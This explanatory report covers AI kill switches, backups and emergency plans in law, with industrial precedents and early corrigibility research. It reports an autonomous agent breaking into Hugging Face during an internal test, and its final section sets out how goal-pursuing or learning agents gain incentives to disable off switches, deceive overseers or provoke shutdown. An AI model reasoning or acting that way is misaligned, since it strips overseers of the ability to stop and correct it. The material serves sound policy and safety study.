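# Emergency plans, backup systems and kill switches as legal requirements for AI

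## Three contingency measures and how large AI models are run

Contingency measures for AI are arrangements that companies or governments make in advance in case an AI system causes serious harm. They also cover *loss of control*, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Laws and bills repeatedly include three such measures. An *emergency plan* is a written procedure that sets out who does what when a serious incident occurs. *Redundancy* means having spare or backup systems that take over when the main one fails, is damaged or shuts down. A *kill switch* is a technical means of stopping an AI system quickly, which engineers have to build in beforehand.

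The three measures apply at different times. People write the emergency plan before an incident, while there is still time to debate who has authority to act and what counts as serious. They use the kill switch during an incident to stop ongoing harm. They turn to backups once a service is down, because somebody still needs what it did, whether a fire, an attacker or the kill switch brought it down. The measures also depend on one another. For example, a kill switch is not much use at night if nobody on duty knows from the plan whether they are allowed to use it.

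The term "kill switch" covers different types and levels of switch for different kinds of failure, as the German broadcaster DW explained. A company can slow a model down, cut off one customer, disable one ability or stop the whole model. Choosing among steps that range from slowing a model to stopping it, based on how grave the danger is, is called *graduated response*. A company can also stop a model without destroying it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model. The office of Congressman Lieu, the bill's sponsor, says the reason for keeping such records is to learn from failures.

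### How a company runs a frontier model

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers usually define these models by the computing power used to train them. California's current law starts at 10^26 arithmetic operations and the EU's heaviest duties start at 10^25, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

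Training produces a set of files that hold the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. According to CSIS, these numbers scale the signals passing between the neurons of a network, and so determine how an input turns into an output. For shutdown law, the important property of weights is that they can be copied like any other data. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

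The company itself makes many copies of the model. It loads the weights onto servers in several data centers, often on hardware rented from a cloud provider, and each group of servers holds a complete working model. Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called *inference*. Routing software sends each request to a group of servers with spare capacity, which computes the answer, and the next request may go to a different building or country. So unplugging a single machine would not stop the model. If an engineer switches off a rack or a whole site, the traffic moves elsewhere and most users notice nothing.

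Outsiders reach the model through accounts. Some type into a chat window. Others are companies whose software sends requests automatically through a programming interface, so a shop's help desk or a bank's document checker may depend on the model without customers knowing. Accounts make it easy for the company running the model to intervene, since it can refuse one user, limit everyone's rate of requests or close the interface altogether. Closing the interface does not by itself stop inference, because the servers can keep running the model for the company's own staff. The House bill therefore lists closing access and stopping inference as separate abilities.

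Companies use their models internally for testing, writing code and research before they release them. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent combined a version of OpenAI's GPT with a model that OpenAI had not yet released, and that the break-in began during an internal evaluation. Cutting off paying customers would not have stopped an unreleased model running in an internal test.

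That agent also illustrates a newer way of using models. In a chat, the model produces text and a person decides what to do with it. An *agent* is a model that other software connects to tools. The software carries out the model's output as a command (open this page, run this program), feeds the result back, and requests the next step, perhaps thousands of times without a person in between. Stopping inference keeps the model from choosing further steps, but it does not undo the steps already taken, and a program that the agent started on someone else's computer may keep running. Stopping an agent therefore does not always put it in a *safe state*, a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. For example, an agent halted halfway through moving a hospital's records from one database to another is not in a safe state.

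Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. People can then run these *open-weight models* on their own hardware, without an account or any connection to the developer. The developer can take down the download page and stop its own servers, but it has almost no power over copies already downloaded, even if it is ordered to shut them down.

### A duty to build a switch and a power to order its use

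Public debate about kill switches tends to conflate two legal instruments. A *shutdown capability duty* requires a company to build a kill switch and keep it working at all times. A *shutdown order* is a command from a public authority, issued in an emergency, to use the switch or restrict a model in some other way. A law can contain either without the other.

California's S.B. 1047 of 2024 is an example of a capability duty. According to the official digest, reproduced by the legislative tracker LegiPlex, the bill would have required a developer to implement "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to a later California State Assembly analysis. The EU has a similar duty for systems its AI Act calls high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must supply such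 a system in a form that lets human overseers, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt it "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. These overseers work for the organization using the system, and the article gives no public official a say in when they stop it.

The best example of an order with no accompanying capability duty is the export controls that the US Commerce Department placed on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, though nobody described them as a kill switch at the time. The department acted after the government learned of a method for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as Roll Call reported, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

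An order can only work through the controls a company already has. In this episode, Anthropic could shut out all users but not just some of them, so an order aimed at some users cut off everyone. If a statute had required Anthropic beforehand to be able to restrict access by category of user, the outcome might have been milder. However, nationality is unusually hard for a website to check, and this is only one case.

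A duty alone has the opposite weakness. The company has a working switch, but only the company may decide to use it. It loses money and customers with every hour of downtime, and it may honestly believe that a smaller fix will do. The main argument for leaving the decision with the company is that it knows its own system far better than any agency does, and that an official with an emergency power can misjudge a danger or abuse the power.

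The House bill combines the two instruments, with separate penalties for neglecting the switch and for defying an order, but this does not settle how they should work. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such switches, what the switches would turn off and when using them would be justified. Only the second is an engineering question. The other two concern orders, and a company could build an excellent switch without answering them.

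### Why backups and kill switches pull against each other

Engineers add backups so that a service keeps running if any one part fails. A kill switch is meant to shut the service down, but a backup may keep it running unless engineers plan for how the two interact.

Large online services run software that detects unresponsive servers and starts replacements or sends the traffic to another site. Unless it has been programmed to tell the difference, this software reacts the same way whether a server burned out or an engineer deliberately turned it off. An emergency stop at one data center can therefore trigger an automatic restart at another. Customers' backup arrangements can also undermine a stop. Suppose a hospital group uses a model to sort patient messages and, as a precaution, has arranged to reach the same model through a second cloud provider. If the developer stops its own servers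 but nobody tells the second provider, the hospital group's software switches to that provider and keeps using the dangerous model.

Without backups, a kill switch can cut people off from services they need, so removing the backups is not a solution. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warned that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organizations must plan for one. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the same concern about business continuity. The bill's drafters evidently recognized this problem too. The Department of Homeland Security would have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power and water, when it writes the rules on shutdown capability.

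Whether a backup conflicts with a kill switch depends largely on what the backup runs. If a hospital falls back on a second copy of the same weights, the model that the switch was meant to stop keeps running. If it falls back on a different company's model, or on two clerks and a telephone, the switch can stop the original model while patients still get answers. The House bill mentions moving dependent operations to "a backup system or an earlier version" of the technology. An earlier version is cheap and familiar, but it may share the flaw that made the newer model dangerous, since developers often build each version from the last. Safety engineers use the term *common-cause failure* for a single fault that disables the main system and its backups together. With AI, the shared fault could be worse than an outage, because the backup might keep running and misbehave in the same way.

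Good backups probably also make a kill switch easier to use. An official or executive who knows that a shutdown would leave hospitals without a tool they rely on has a strong reason to wait for more evidence, and if the harm is spreading, waiting allows more of it. That reason is weaker if they know the hospitals can manage for a week. This is an argument from incentives, not a finding, but it suggests that a legislature that wants a usable switch should care about backups even if it doesn't care about convenience.

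### The law in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in enacted law, although its power to recall models is weaker than the word "recall" suggests. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93* of the AI Act, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for such models since 2 August 2026. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 24 August the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, reminded companies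 that it could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for Brussels to say this in connection with actual incidents.

Article 93 is the nearest thing to a shutdown order for AI models in the EU's enacted law, but CSIS found that the legislators who negotiated the AI Act never considered a mandatory shutdown authority. Both can be true if Article 93 is a power over whether Europeans can obtain a model. Its wording does not obviously cover a copy that a company runs for itself on servers in Texas.

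The EU's stop-button duty is law but does not yet apply. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, the National Law Review reported. For AI inside products, the duty applies from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

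California law requires something close to an emergency plan, but not a kill switch. S.B. 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.law), the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A developer can meet these requirements without being able to shut its models down. In 2026 Governor Newsom also signed S.B. 813, which sets up a framework for *independent verification organizations* (outside bodies that check AI models and systems for safety risks), and A.B. 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

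California has proposed going much further. On 18 November 2026, the office of Governor Newsom, who vetoed the 2024 bill, released recommendations that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations would combine a capability duty with a shutdown order, but neither is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

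By mid-2026, other states had settled on the lighter approach. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, and Illinois's S.B. 315 both rely on published safety protocols and incident reports. CSIS, whose comparison runs through June 2026, found no kill-switch provision in either measure or in Michigan's pending bill, and concluded that the idea had lost traction. A few weeks later, Hugging Face suffered a break-in, and within days kill switches were under discussion in Congress again.

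No federal statute yet requires a frontier developer to be able to stop its own model. The House bill, H.R. 9917, is dated 23 July 2026 in the U.S. House of Representatives' official record and has not become law. The federal government can still act without a shutdown law, as it did in June when export controls made two models unavailable to every user.

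## Before AI: plans, backups and shutoffs required in other industries

Operators of reactors, chemical plants, factory machines and trading systems have had to keep emergency plans, backups or shutoffs for decades. Their experience is useful to anyone drafting an AI law because some of these measures have been needed in real emergencies. Important parts of them failed in two well-known cases, at a Japanese nuclear plant in 2011 and an American trading firm in 2012.

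### Emergency plans at nuclear and chemical sites

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and officials had to improvise their advice to nearby residents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, tightened its planning rules in *Emergency Planning* (1980). The current version, *Emergency plans* (section 50.47 of the Code of Federal Regulations), bars the NRC from issuing a power reactor's first operating license until the agency finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency.

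The plans must meet sixteen standards. The company must define who does what on each shift, keep enough staff on site at all times, run equipment to track a release, and estimate how long an evacuation would take. State and local governments prepare to warn, shelter or evacuate people within about 10 miles of the plant, and to protect food supplies within about 50 miles. The company can recommend an evacuation, but public officials order it.

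*Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations sets deadlines for declaring and reporting emergencies at nuclear plants. The company must set *emergency action levels* in advance, which are conditions, such as a certain pressure inside the containment building, that place an event in one of four classes, from "unusual event" up to "general emergency". State and local governments must agree to the first set, and the NRC must approve it. Once operators have indications that the plant has crossed a level, the company has 15 minutes to declare the emergency and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. It may not treat the time as a grace period to fix the plant and avoid the declaration, as managers would usually be tempted to do.

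The Code of Federal Regulations also gives people on shift some discretion. A plant may depart from the conditions of its license if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would provide it. A licensed senior operator has to approve the departure, and that person is far more likely to be in the control room than at company headquarters.

Each site must exercise its own plan every two years. On the same schedule, state and local authorities with a role in the response must join a full exercise, in which people and equipment actually move. The company must submit the scenario to the NRC at least 60 days ahead, but write it so that participants can't simply anticipate what will happen. Over eight years, the scenarios must include an armed attack, a rapid escalation to one of the two most serious emergency classes, and an event with little or no release of radiation. Including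 a mild event is sensible, because a team that only practices for catastrophes may learn to evacuate people unnecessarily.

The NRC and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) grade the results and divide the work under a *Memorandum of Understanding Between NRC and FEMA*. The NRC judges the plant, while FEMA judges the state and local governments and passes its findings to the NRC. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1998), FEMA based its view of each site mainly on the exercises held every two years. The company must also critique its own exercises and drills and correct the weaknesses it finds.

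If an exercise does not test the plan well enough, the NRC requires another one. If the agency finds that preparedness is inadequate and the company does not correct the problem within four months, the commissioners decide whether to shut the plant down. The company can argue against a shutdown on the grounds that the flaws matter little at that plant or that temporary measures make up for them. The rule is stricter for some newly built reactors. If FEMA finds deficiencies after the first full exercise, the reactor may run at no more than 5% of its power until the authorities correct them.

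Utilities have complained about the effort. In 1992 Virginia Electric Power Company petitioned the NRC to replace the annual exercise with one every two years. According to the NRC's (1996) summary of the petition, the company considered the annual requirement resource-intensive and of marginal importance to safety. The NRC moved to the two-year interval. It has also made planning more flexible. Its *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) allows smaller planning zones for smaller plants, and in July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed offering performance-based planning to every type of reactor.

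The European rules for chemical sites are named after Seveso, an Italian town near a plant that released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, requires two emergency plans for sites in the upper of its two hazard tiers. The operator consults the people who work there and writes an internal plan for the site. Public authorities write an external plan for the surrounding area within two years of receiving the operator's information, and local residents get an early chance to comment on it. Operators and authorities must each review and test their own plans at least every three years.

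In Europe, the people who write a plan also test it, whereas the American system uses an outside evaluator. European national authorities must still prohibit a site from operating if its measures against major accidents are seriously deficient. Public authorities have not always complied with their own duties. In the 2012 to 2014 reporting period, under the previous directive, 407 upper-tier sites, about 12% of the total, had no external plan. Testing of external plans remained a problem in 2019 to 2022, according to a European Commission statement carried by EU Reporter.

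It is harder to tell whether this planning reduces harm. The same statement reported fewer than 22 major accidents a year in the EU, with less damaging effects than before. That is roughly one accident a year for every 500 of the about 11,000 sites the directive covers. But there is no comparison group, and better equipment or the closure of old plants could explain much of the improvement. According to AgenSIR's *Seveso disaster*, the Commission cited the 2019 fire in Rouen and the 2021 explosion in Leverkusen as signs that the risks persist.

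No US nuclear plant has declared a general emergency since Three Mile Island, so nobody has had to carry out a full evacuation under the 1980 rules. Researchers have studied evacuations from other disasters instead. In a 2005 study for the NRC, Sandia National Laboratories examined 50 US evacuations of at least 1,000 people each and found that they went more efficiently where residents already knew the warning signals. This supports the yearly leaflets and siren tests, but it is a correlation, and the places differed in many other ways.

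Evacuation can also kill people. In a retrospective cohort study of 715 residents of five nursing homes near Japan's Fukushima plant, Nomura and colleagues (2013) found that mortality after the accident was 2.7 times its earlier level. The ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.9 between homes, so how staff handled the move probably mattered a good deal. The NRC now plans to consider a rule requiring protective actions to be likely to do more good than harm, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm*.

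### Backups and common-cause failure

Designers of nuclear plants follow a *single-failure* rule, under which no single failure may disable a safety function. For electric power, Criterion 17 in the Code of Federal Regulations requires onsite supplies with enough "independence, redundancy, and testability to perform their safety functions assuming a single failure". The designer assumes that the plant has lost the outside grid and that one more component has failed, such as a diesel generator that will not start. The design passes if the remaining equipment can still cool the reactor. Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, reviewers check this combination and how the plant would withstand a *station blackout* of a given length, which is the loss of both the grid and the emergency generators.

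*Appendix A to Part 50* defines several failures that follow from one event as a single failure, so the rule takes shared causes into account. But engineers mostly apply it component by component. They handle floods and earthquakes under a separate criterion, which requires someone to predict how large these could be.

Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail at once is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000. A shared cause of failure can make that chance much higher.

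Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as bad fuel in a shared tank. That cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each generator also fails independently with probability 0.009, so two independent failures coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, so the plant loses both generators about once in 900 demands, eleven times as often as in the simple calculation.

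Buying a third generator of the same kind hardly helps. Three independent generators would fail together once in a million demands, but three that share a tank would still fail together about once in 1,000, because bad fuel stops all of them. The money is better spent on separate tanks, because if only a hundredth of failures were shared, two generators would fail together about once in 5,000 demands.

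Fukushima Daiichi is the standard example of such a failure, although its shutoff worked. When the earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. on 11 March 2011, control rods stopped the chain reaction in the three running reactors within seconds. A stopped reactor still gives off heat from radioactive decay, several percent of its full power at first, and pumps have to keep cooling it for days. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 meters high overtopped defenses designed for a wave less than half that height. It flooded generators, switchboards and batteries, leaving the site with one working emergency diesel out of 13, and all three reactors melted down.

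The surviving generator belonged to reactor 6, and operators used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 cool. It stood on higher ground and was air-cooled, so it did not depend on the seawater pumps that the wave had wrecked. Its location and cooling system made it more useful that afternoon than a dozen other generators. Japan's safety guide had not required designers to plan for a long station blackout, on the assumption that crews would soon restore power.

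The United States has had a rule on station blackout at nuclear plants since 1988. In a 2003 evaluation, NRC staff used the plants' own risk calculations to estimate that the rule had cut the yearly chance of a blackout damaging a reactor core by about 3 in 100,000 per reactor, close to what the agency had forecast. This is one of the few attempts to measure what a backup mandate achieved. However, the estimate comes from engineering models rather than accident counts, and its accuracy depends on their assumptions about floods and other shared causes of failure.

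### Emergency stops on machines

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, which a new regulation is due to replace on 20 January 2027, requires most machines to have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. The stop must halt the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating additional risks. The international standard ISO 13850 covers the design. The stop overrides every other function in every operating mode. The button stays engaged after someone presses it, and once it is released, the machine must not restart until a person gives a separate start command.

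Cutting the power is not always the safest way to stop a machine. A heavy rotor may spin for minutes after losing power, so the standard lets designers either cut power immediately or brake under power first. A crane that lifts steel with an electromagnet will drop its load if the current fails. If a worker's hand is caught between two rollers, the rollers must open or reverse, and the directive allows the emergency stop to trigger such protective movements. It also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. A nuclear reactor is an extreme case because it needs pumps and power for days after it stops.

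Under the directive, the emergency stop button supplements guards and other protections but cannot replace them. When several machines work together, the button must also stop any connected equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running. For example, a button that stops a conveyor must also stop a dangerous saw connected to it.

Little direct evidence shows how many injuries these buttons prevent, partly because stops that prevent an injury go unreported. Chinniah (2015) reviewed 106 serious and fatal accidents with moving machinery in Quebec and found causes such as easy access to moving parts, missing guards and workers bypassing safeguards. This fits the directive's treatment of the button as secondary to other safeguards, though a review of accidents cannot show how often a stop succeeded.

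There is better evidence that enforcing workplace safety rules reduces injuries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had randomly chosen to inspect with 409 similar workplaces it had not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The inspectors looked at safety in general, so the result is not specific evidence about emergency stops. It suggests that a legislature should budget for inspectors as well as write the rule.

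### Knight Capital and the rules for trading algorithms

Stock trading is probably the closest precedent for AI, because trading firms also have to stop software that acts faster than people can follow. Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, reconstructed the firm's collapse in an October 2013 order.

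Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012 its staff updated the eight servers that ran SMARS so the firm could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, an on-off marker that had once activated a function named Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

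At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff an error message that mentioned Power Peg. It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. The old function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter elsewhere in the code without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders when it should have stopped.

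Knight had no procedure for this kind of incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers because they thought the update had caused the trouble. This made things worse, because the old code was still on those servers and incoming orders now activated Power Peg on all eight.

The orders stopped at about 10:15, after about 45 minutes. While processing 212 customer orders, SMARS had made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million, part of it later, as it got rid of these positions. Investors rescued the firm within a week with $400 million, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

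The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already covered this kind of failure. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and it had applied in full since 30 November 2011, eight months before the loss. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule does not expressly require a kill switch.

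Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions piled up, but had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. It also had nothing that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, which would have exposed the fault almost immediately. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was small next to the $460 million loss, and if the risk of such a loss did not make Knight test carefully, the threat of a fine probably would not have either.

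The EU's explicit kill-switch rule came after Knight. The Commission adopted Delegated Regulation 2017/589 in July 2016, and it has applied since 3 January 2018. Under Article 12, a firm that trades by algorithm must have a "kill functionality" that lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all exchanges. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client was responsible for each order. Another article requires the firm to be able to shut down its algorithms without disrupting the market. A companion regulation requires exchanges to have their own kill function, which helps if a firm has lost control of its systems and cannot cancel its orders.

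This switch only withdraws orders that are still waiting. It does not reverse completed trades, and by itself it does not stop a faulty program from sending new orders. At Knight, most of the damage came from completed trades, so a switch would have helped only if someone had pressed it early and also cut off the router.

No good study has measured whether the trading rules reduced the number or cost of runaway algorithms. Such events are rare, firms have little reason to publicize the ones they catch, and research on the market access rule has concentrated on trading costs and liquidity. Individual cases give mixed evidence. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it and let the rest through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe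 before the trader cancelled the order. The automatic limits and manual stop prevented far larger sales, but the bank still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended, and British regulators fined it £61.6 million.

### What changes when the software can be copied

The usual reasoning about backups is weaker for copies of a program, because two copies that receive the same input will usually fail in the same way. If the generators in the earlier example shared nearly all their failures like this, the chance of losing both would return to almost 1 in 100. A second copy still protects against a fire in the server room, but gives almost no protection against a fault in the program.

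A second program written from scratch is an imperfect backup because it can fail on the same inputs as the first. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two universities independently write 27 versions of one program, then ran every version on the same million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more than if the failures had been independent, and on a few cases eight failed at once. The students made different mistakes, but these tended to affect the same difficult inputs. The exact rate means little for AI because these were student programs. Still, rival AI models are trained on much of the same text, so a second company's model kept in reserve is likely to share some failures with the first.

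Knight Capital's attempted repair shows that another common precaution, going back to an earlier version, can make a failure worse. The engineers did what most people would do after a bad update, but this spread the fault from one server to eight. An AI company that plans to fall back on an older model needs to test the switch beforehand, running the older model under current conditions.

The parts of nuclear emergency planning that concern people carry over fairly well to AI. An AI company could agree in advance on what counts as an emergency, give its staff a short deadline for declaring one, and have outsiders grade its exercises. It would have trouble copying the emergency action levels. Engineers know what a given pressure in a containment building means, but AI companies have no agreed instrument reading for loss of control, so it would often be unclear when a 15-minute deadline had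 begun. AI also has no counterpart to the 10-mile zone. County officials can rehearse with a nuclear plant every two years because the people at risk live around it, but a model's users and the people it could harm may live in any country.

Machinery law requires a stopped machine to stay stopped until a person restarts it. Applied to AI, this rule would prohibit the automatic restarts that can undo a stop in a data center. The duty to stop connected equipment would also apply to AI, but only as far as the company's control extends, which leaves out stolen or published weights. Stopping can be slow even when a company owns all the equipment, since Knight owned all eight of its servers and still needed 45 minutes.

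The EU's trading rule also requires a firm to know which algorithm sent each order, so the firm can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the others alone. AI companies could similarly label their agents' actions, and might then be able to stop one group of agents without cutting off every customer. But trading firms send their orders to a limited number of exchanges, which record them and can cancel those still waiting, while AI agents' actions don't pass through a central exchange that could cancel them.

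## 2015 to 2017: first analyses of the off switch and a first call to require one

A factory's emergency stop works partly because the machine doesn't interfere with the button. Knight Capital's router had a bug, but it could not detect that engineers were trying to stop it. In 2015 and 2016, three groups of researchers used simplified mathematical models to study whether an off switch would still work on a system that can plan ahead or learn from experience. In 2017 the European Parliament recommended kill switches for robots in a non-binding document.

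### Why pursuing a goal can be a reason to avoid shutdown

A robot can have a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it ranks plans by how likely they are to deliver the coffee, a plan that first disables the switch ranks slightly higher because it prevents anyone from switching the robot off before it delivers the coffee.

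Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described the problem in terms of a *utility function*, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Under almost any such function, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected number has an incentive to keep running. They called an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off, despite this incentive. They noted that a shutdown button is easy to build for a simple program but harder for an agent capable enough to consider disabling the button, deceiving the people who might press it, or building a second agent without one.

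"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) sets five conditions for an agent's utility function. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should not try to prevent or cause the press. Any agents it builds should obey the button too. As long as nobody presses the button, the agent should do its normal job. Soares et al. found no function that met all five conditions, and researchers still work from the list, as Nayebi (2026) did at a workshop in January.

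Designers could give the agent a fixed score for shutting down on command, but it would then have a reason to prevent or provoke a shutdown unless the score matched what it would have earned anyway. That amount changes as the agent's prospects change. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from finishing its job. If it gets 20 for shutting down, it gains by giving up a few points to keep people away from the button. If it gets 150, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

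A technique called *utility indifference* makes the agent expect the same score whether or not somebody presses the shutdown button. It adds to the shutdown score the difference between the scores the agent expects without a press and with one. The agent then shuts down on command and will not give up any of its score to make a press more or less likely. But Soares and colleagues showed that the technique fails in two other ways.

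Because the agent is fully compensated for a shutdown, it has no reason to ensure that the shutdown works well. If it writes the software for a building site's heavy machinery, it will not make even a tiny sacrifice to ensure that the machinery obeys the shutdown button.

The other failure is that the agent would arrange its own shutdown whenever its luck was bad. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If it instead built a mechanical arm to press the button on tails, the button would stay unpressed only on heads, so the plan would be worth 10 under the formula. By the same logic, the agent would remove anything that might trigger a shutdown after good luck.

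According to the paper, penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button don't solve the problem either, because the agent would still have a reason to look for a method the penalties don't cover. "Shutdown" is also hard to define, because reaching a safe state can take work. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, taking the structure down safely might require parts of the agent to run for days.

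### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) took a different approach, in which the machine is unsure what people want. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly how much the human would value a certain action. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth zero.

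Let U be the action's value to the human, who knows it. If the robot acts at once, the expected result is the average of U. If it waits for a human who never makes mistakes, the human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so the result is U or zero, whichever is larger. Waiting is therefore at least as good as acting at once or not acting, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative.

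For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Deferring to a faultless human is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The difference of 2 is the average loss that the human prevents.

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e, which contributes 9 − 9e, and a bad action goes ahead with probability e, which contributes −2e. Deferring is therefore worth 9 − 11e, which exceeds the 7 from bypassing the switch only while e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the human is wrong one time in five, deferring is worth 6.8, so bypassing is better for the robot.

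The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's skill. If the chance of the bad outcome is 0.01 instead of 0.1, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot does better on its own if the human is wrong more than about 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain about U has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. This is sometimes the right result. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch.

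A fixed error rate probably understates how reliable the human is. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own version, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake and rarely fail to prevent a disaster.

A robot that knows too little about what people want is not much use to them, so designers can't make it as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, adding uncertainty beyond a certain point made the robot less valuable, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. A company selling such a robot would therefore have a commercial reason to make it more confident, which would weaken the robot's reason to leave the off switch alone.

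### What safe interruptibility guarantees

A system can also learn to avoid its off switch without any planning. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards whatever earned more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting earns, and the robot learns to stay inside. A robot might learn to disable its off switch in the same way.

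Their remedy is to prevent the robot from learning from interruptions. An interruption temporarily overrides the robot's choice of action, and the robot does not treat it as part of the task. They call a system *safely interruptible* if it eventually acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people interrupt it.

Some existing methods, such as Q-learning, already meet this standard. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available next, regardless of what the robot actually does, so forced actions do not distort the estimates in the long run. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, even if it was forced, and so does not meet the standard, but a small change fixes this.

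Newspapers called this work Google's "big red button", but its guarantee is limited. It assumes that the designers chose the right rewards, and it holds only in the long run. For Q-learning and Sarsa, it also requires that the robot can get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover environments where some accidents can't be undone.

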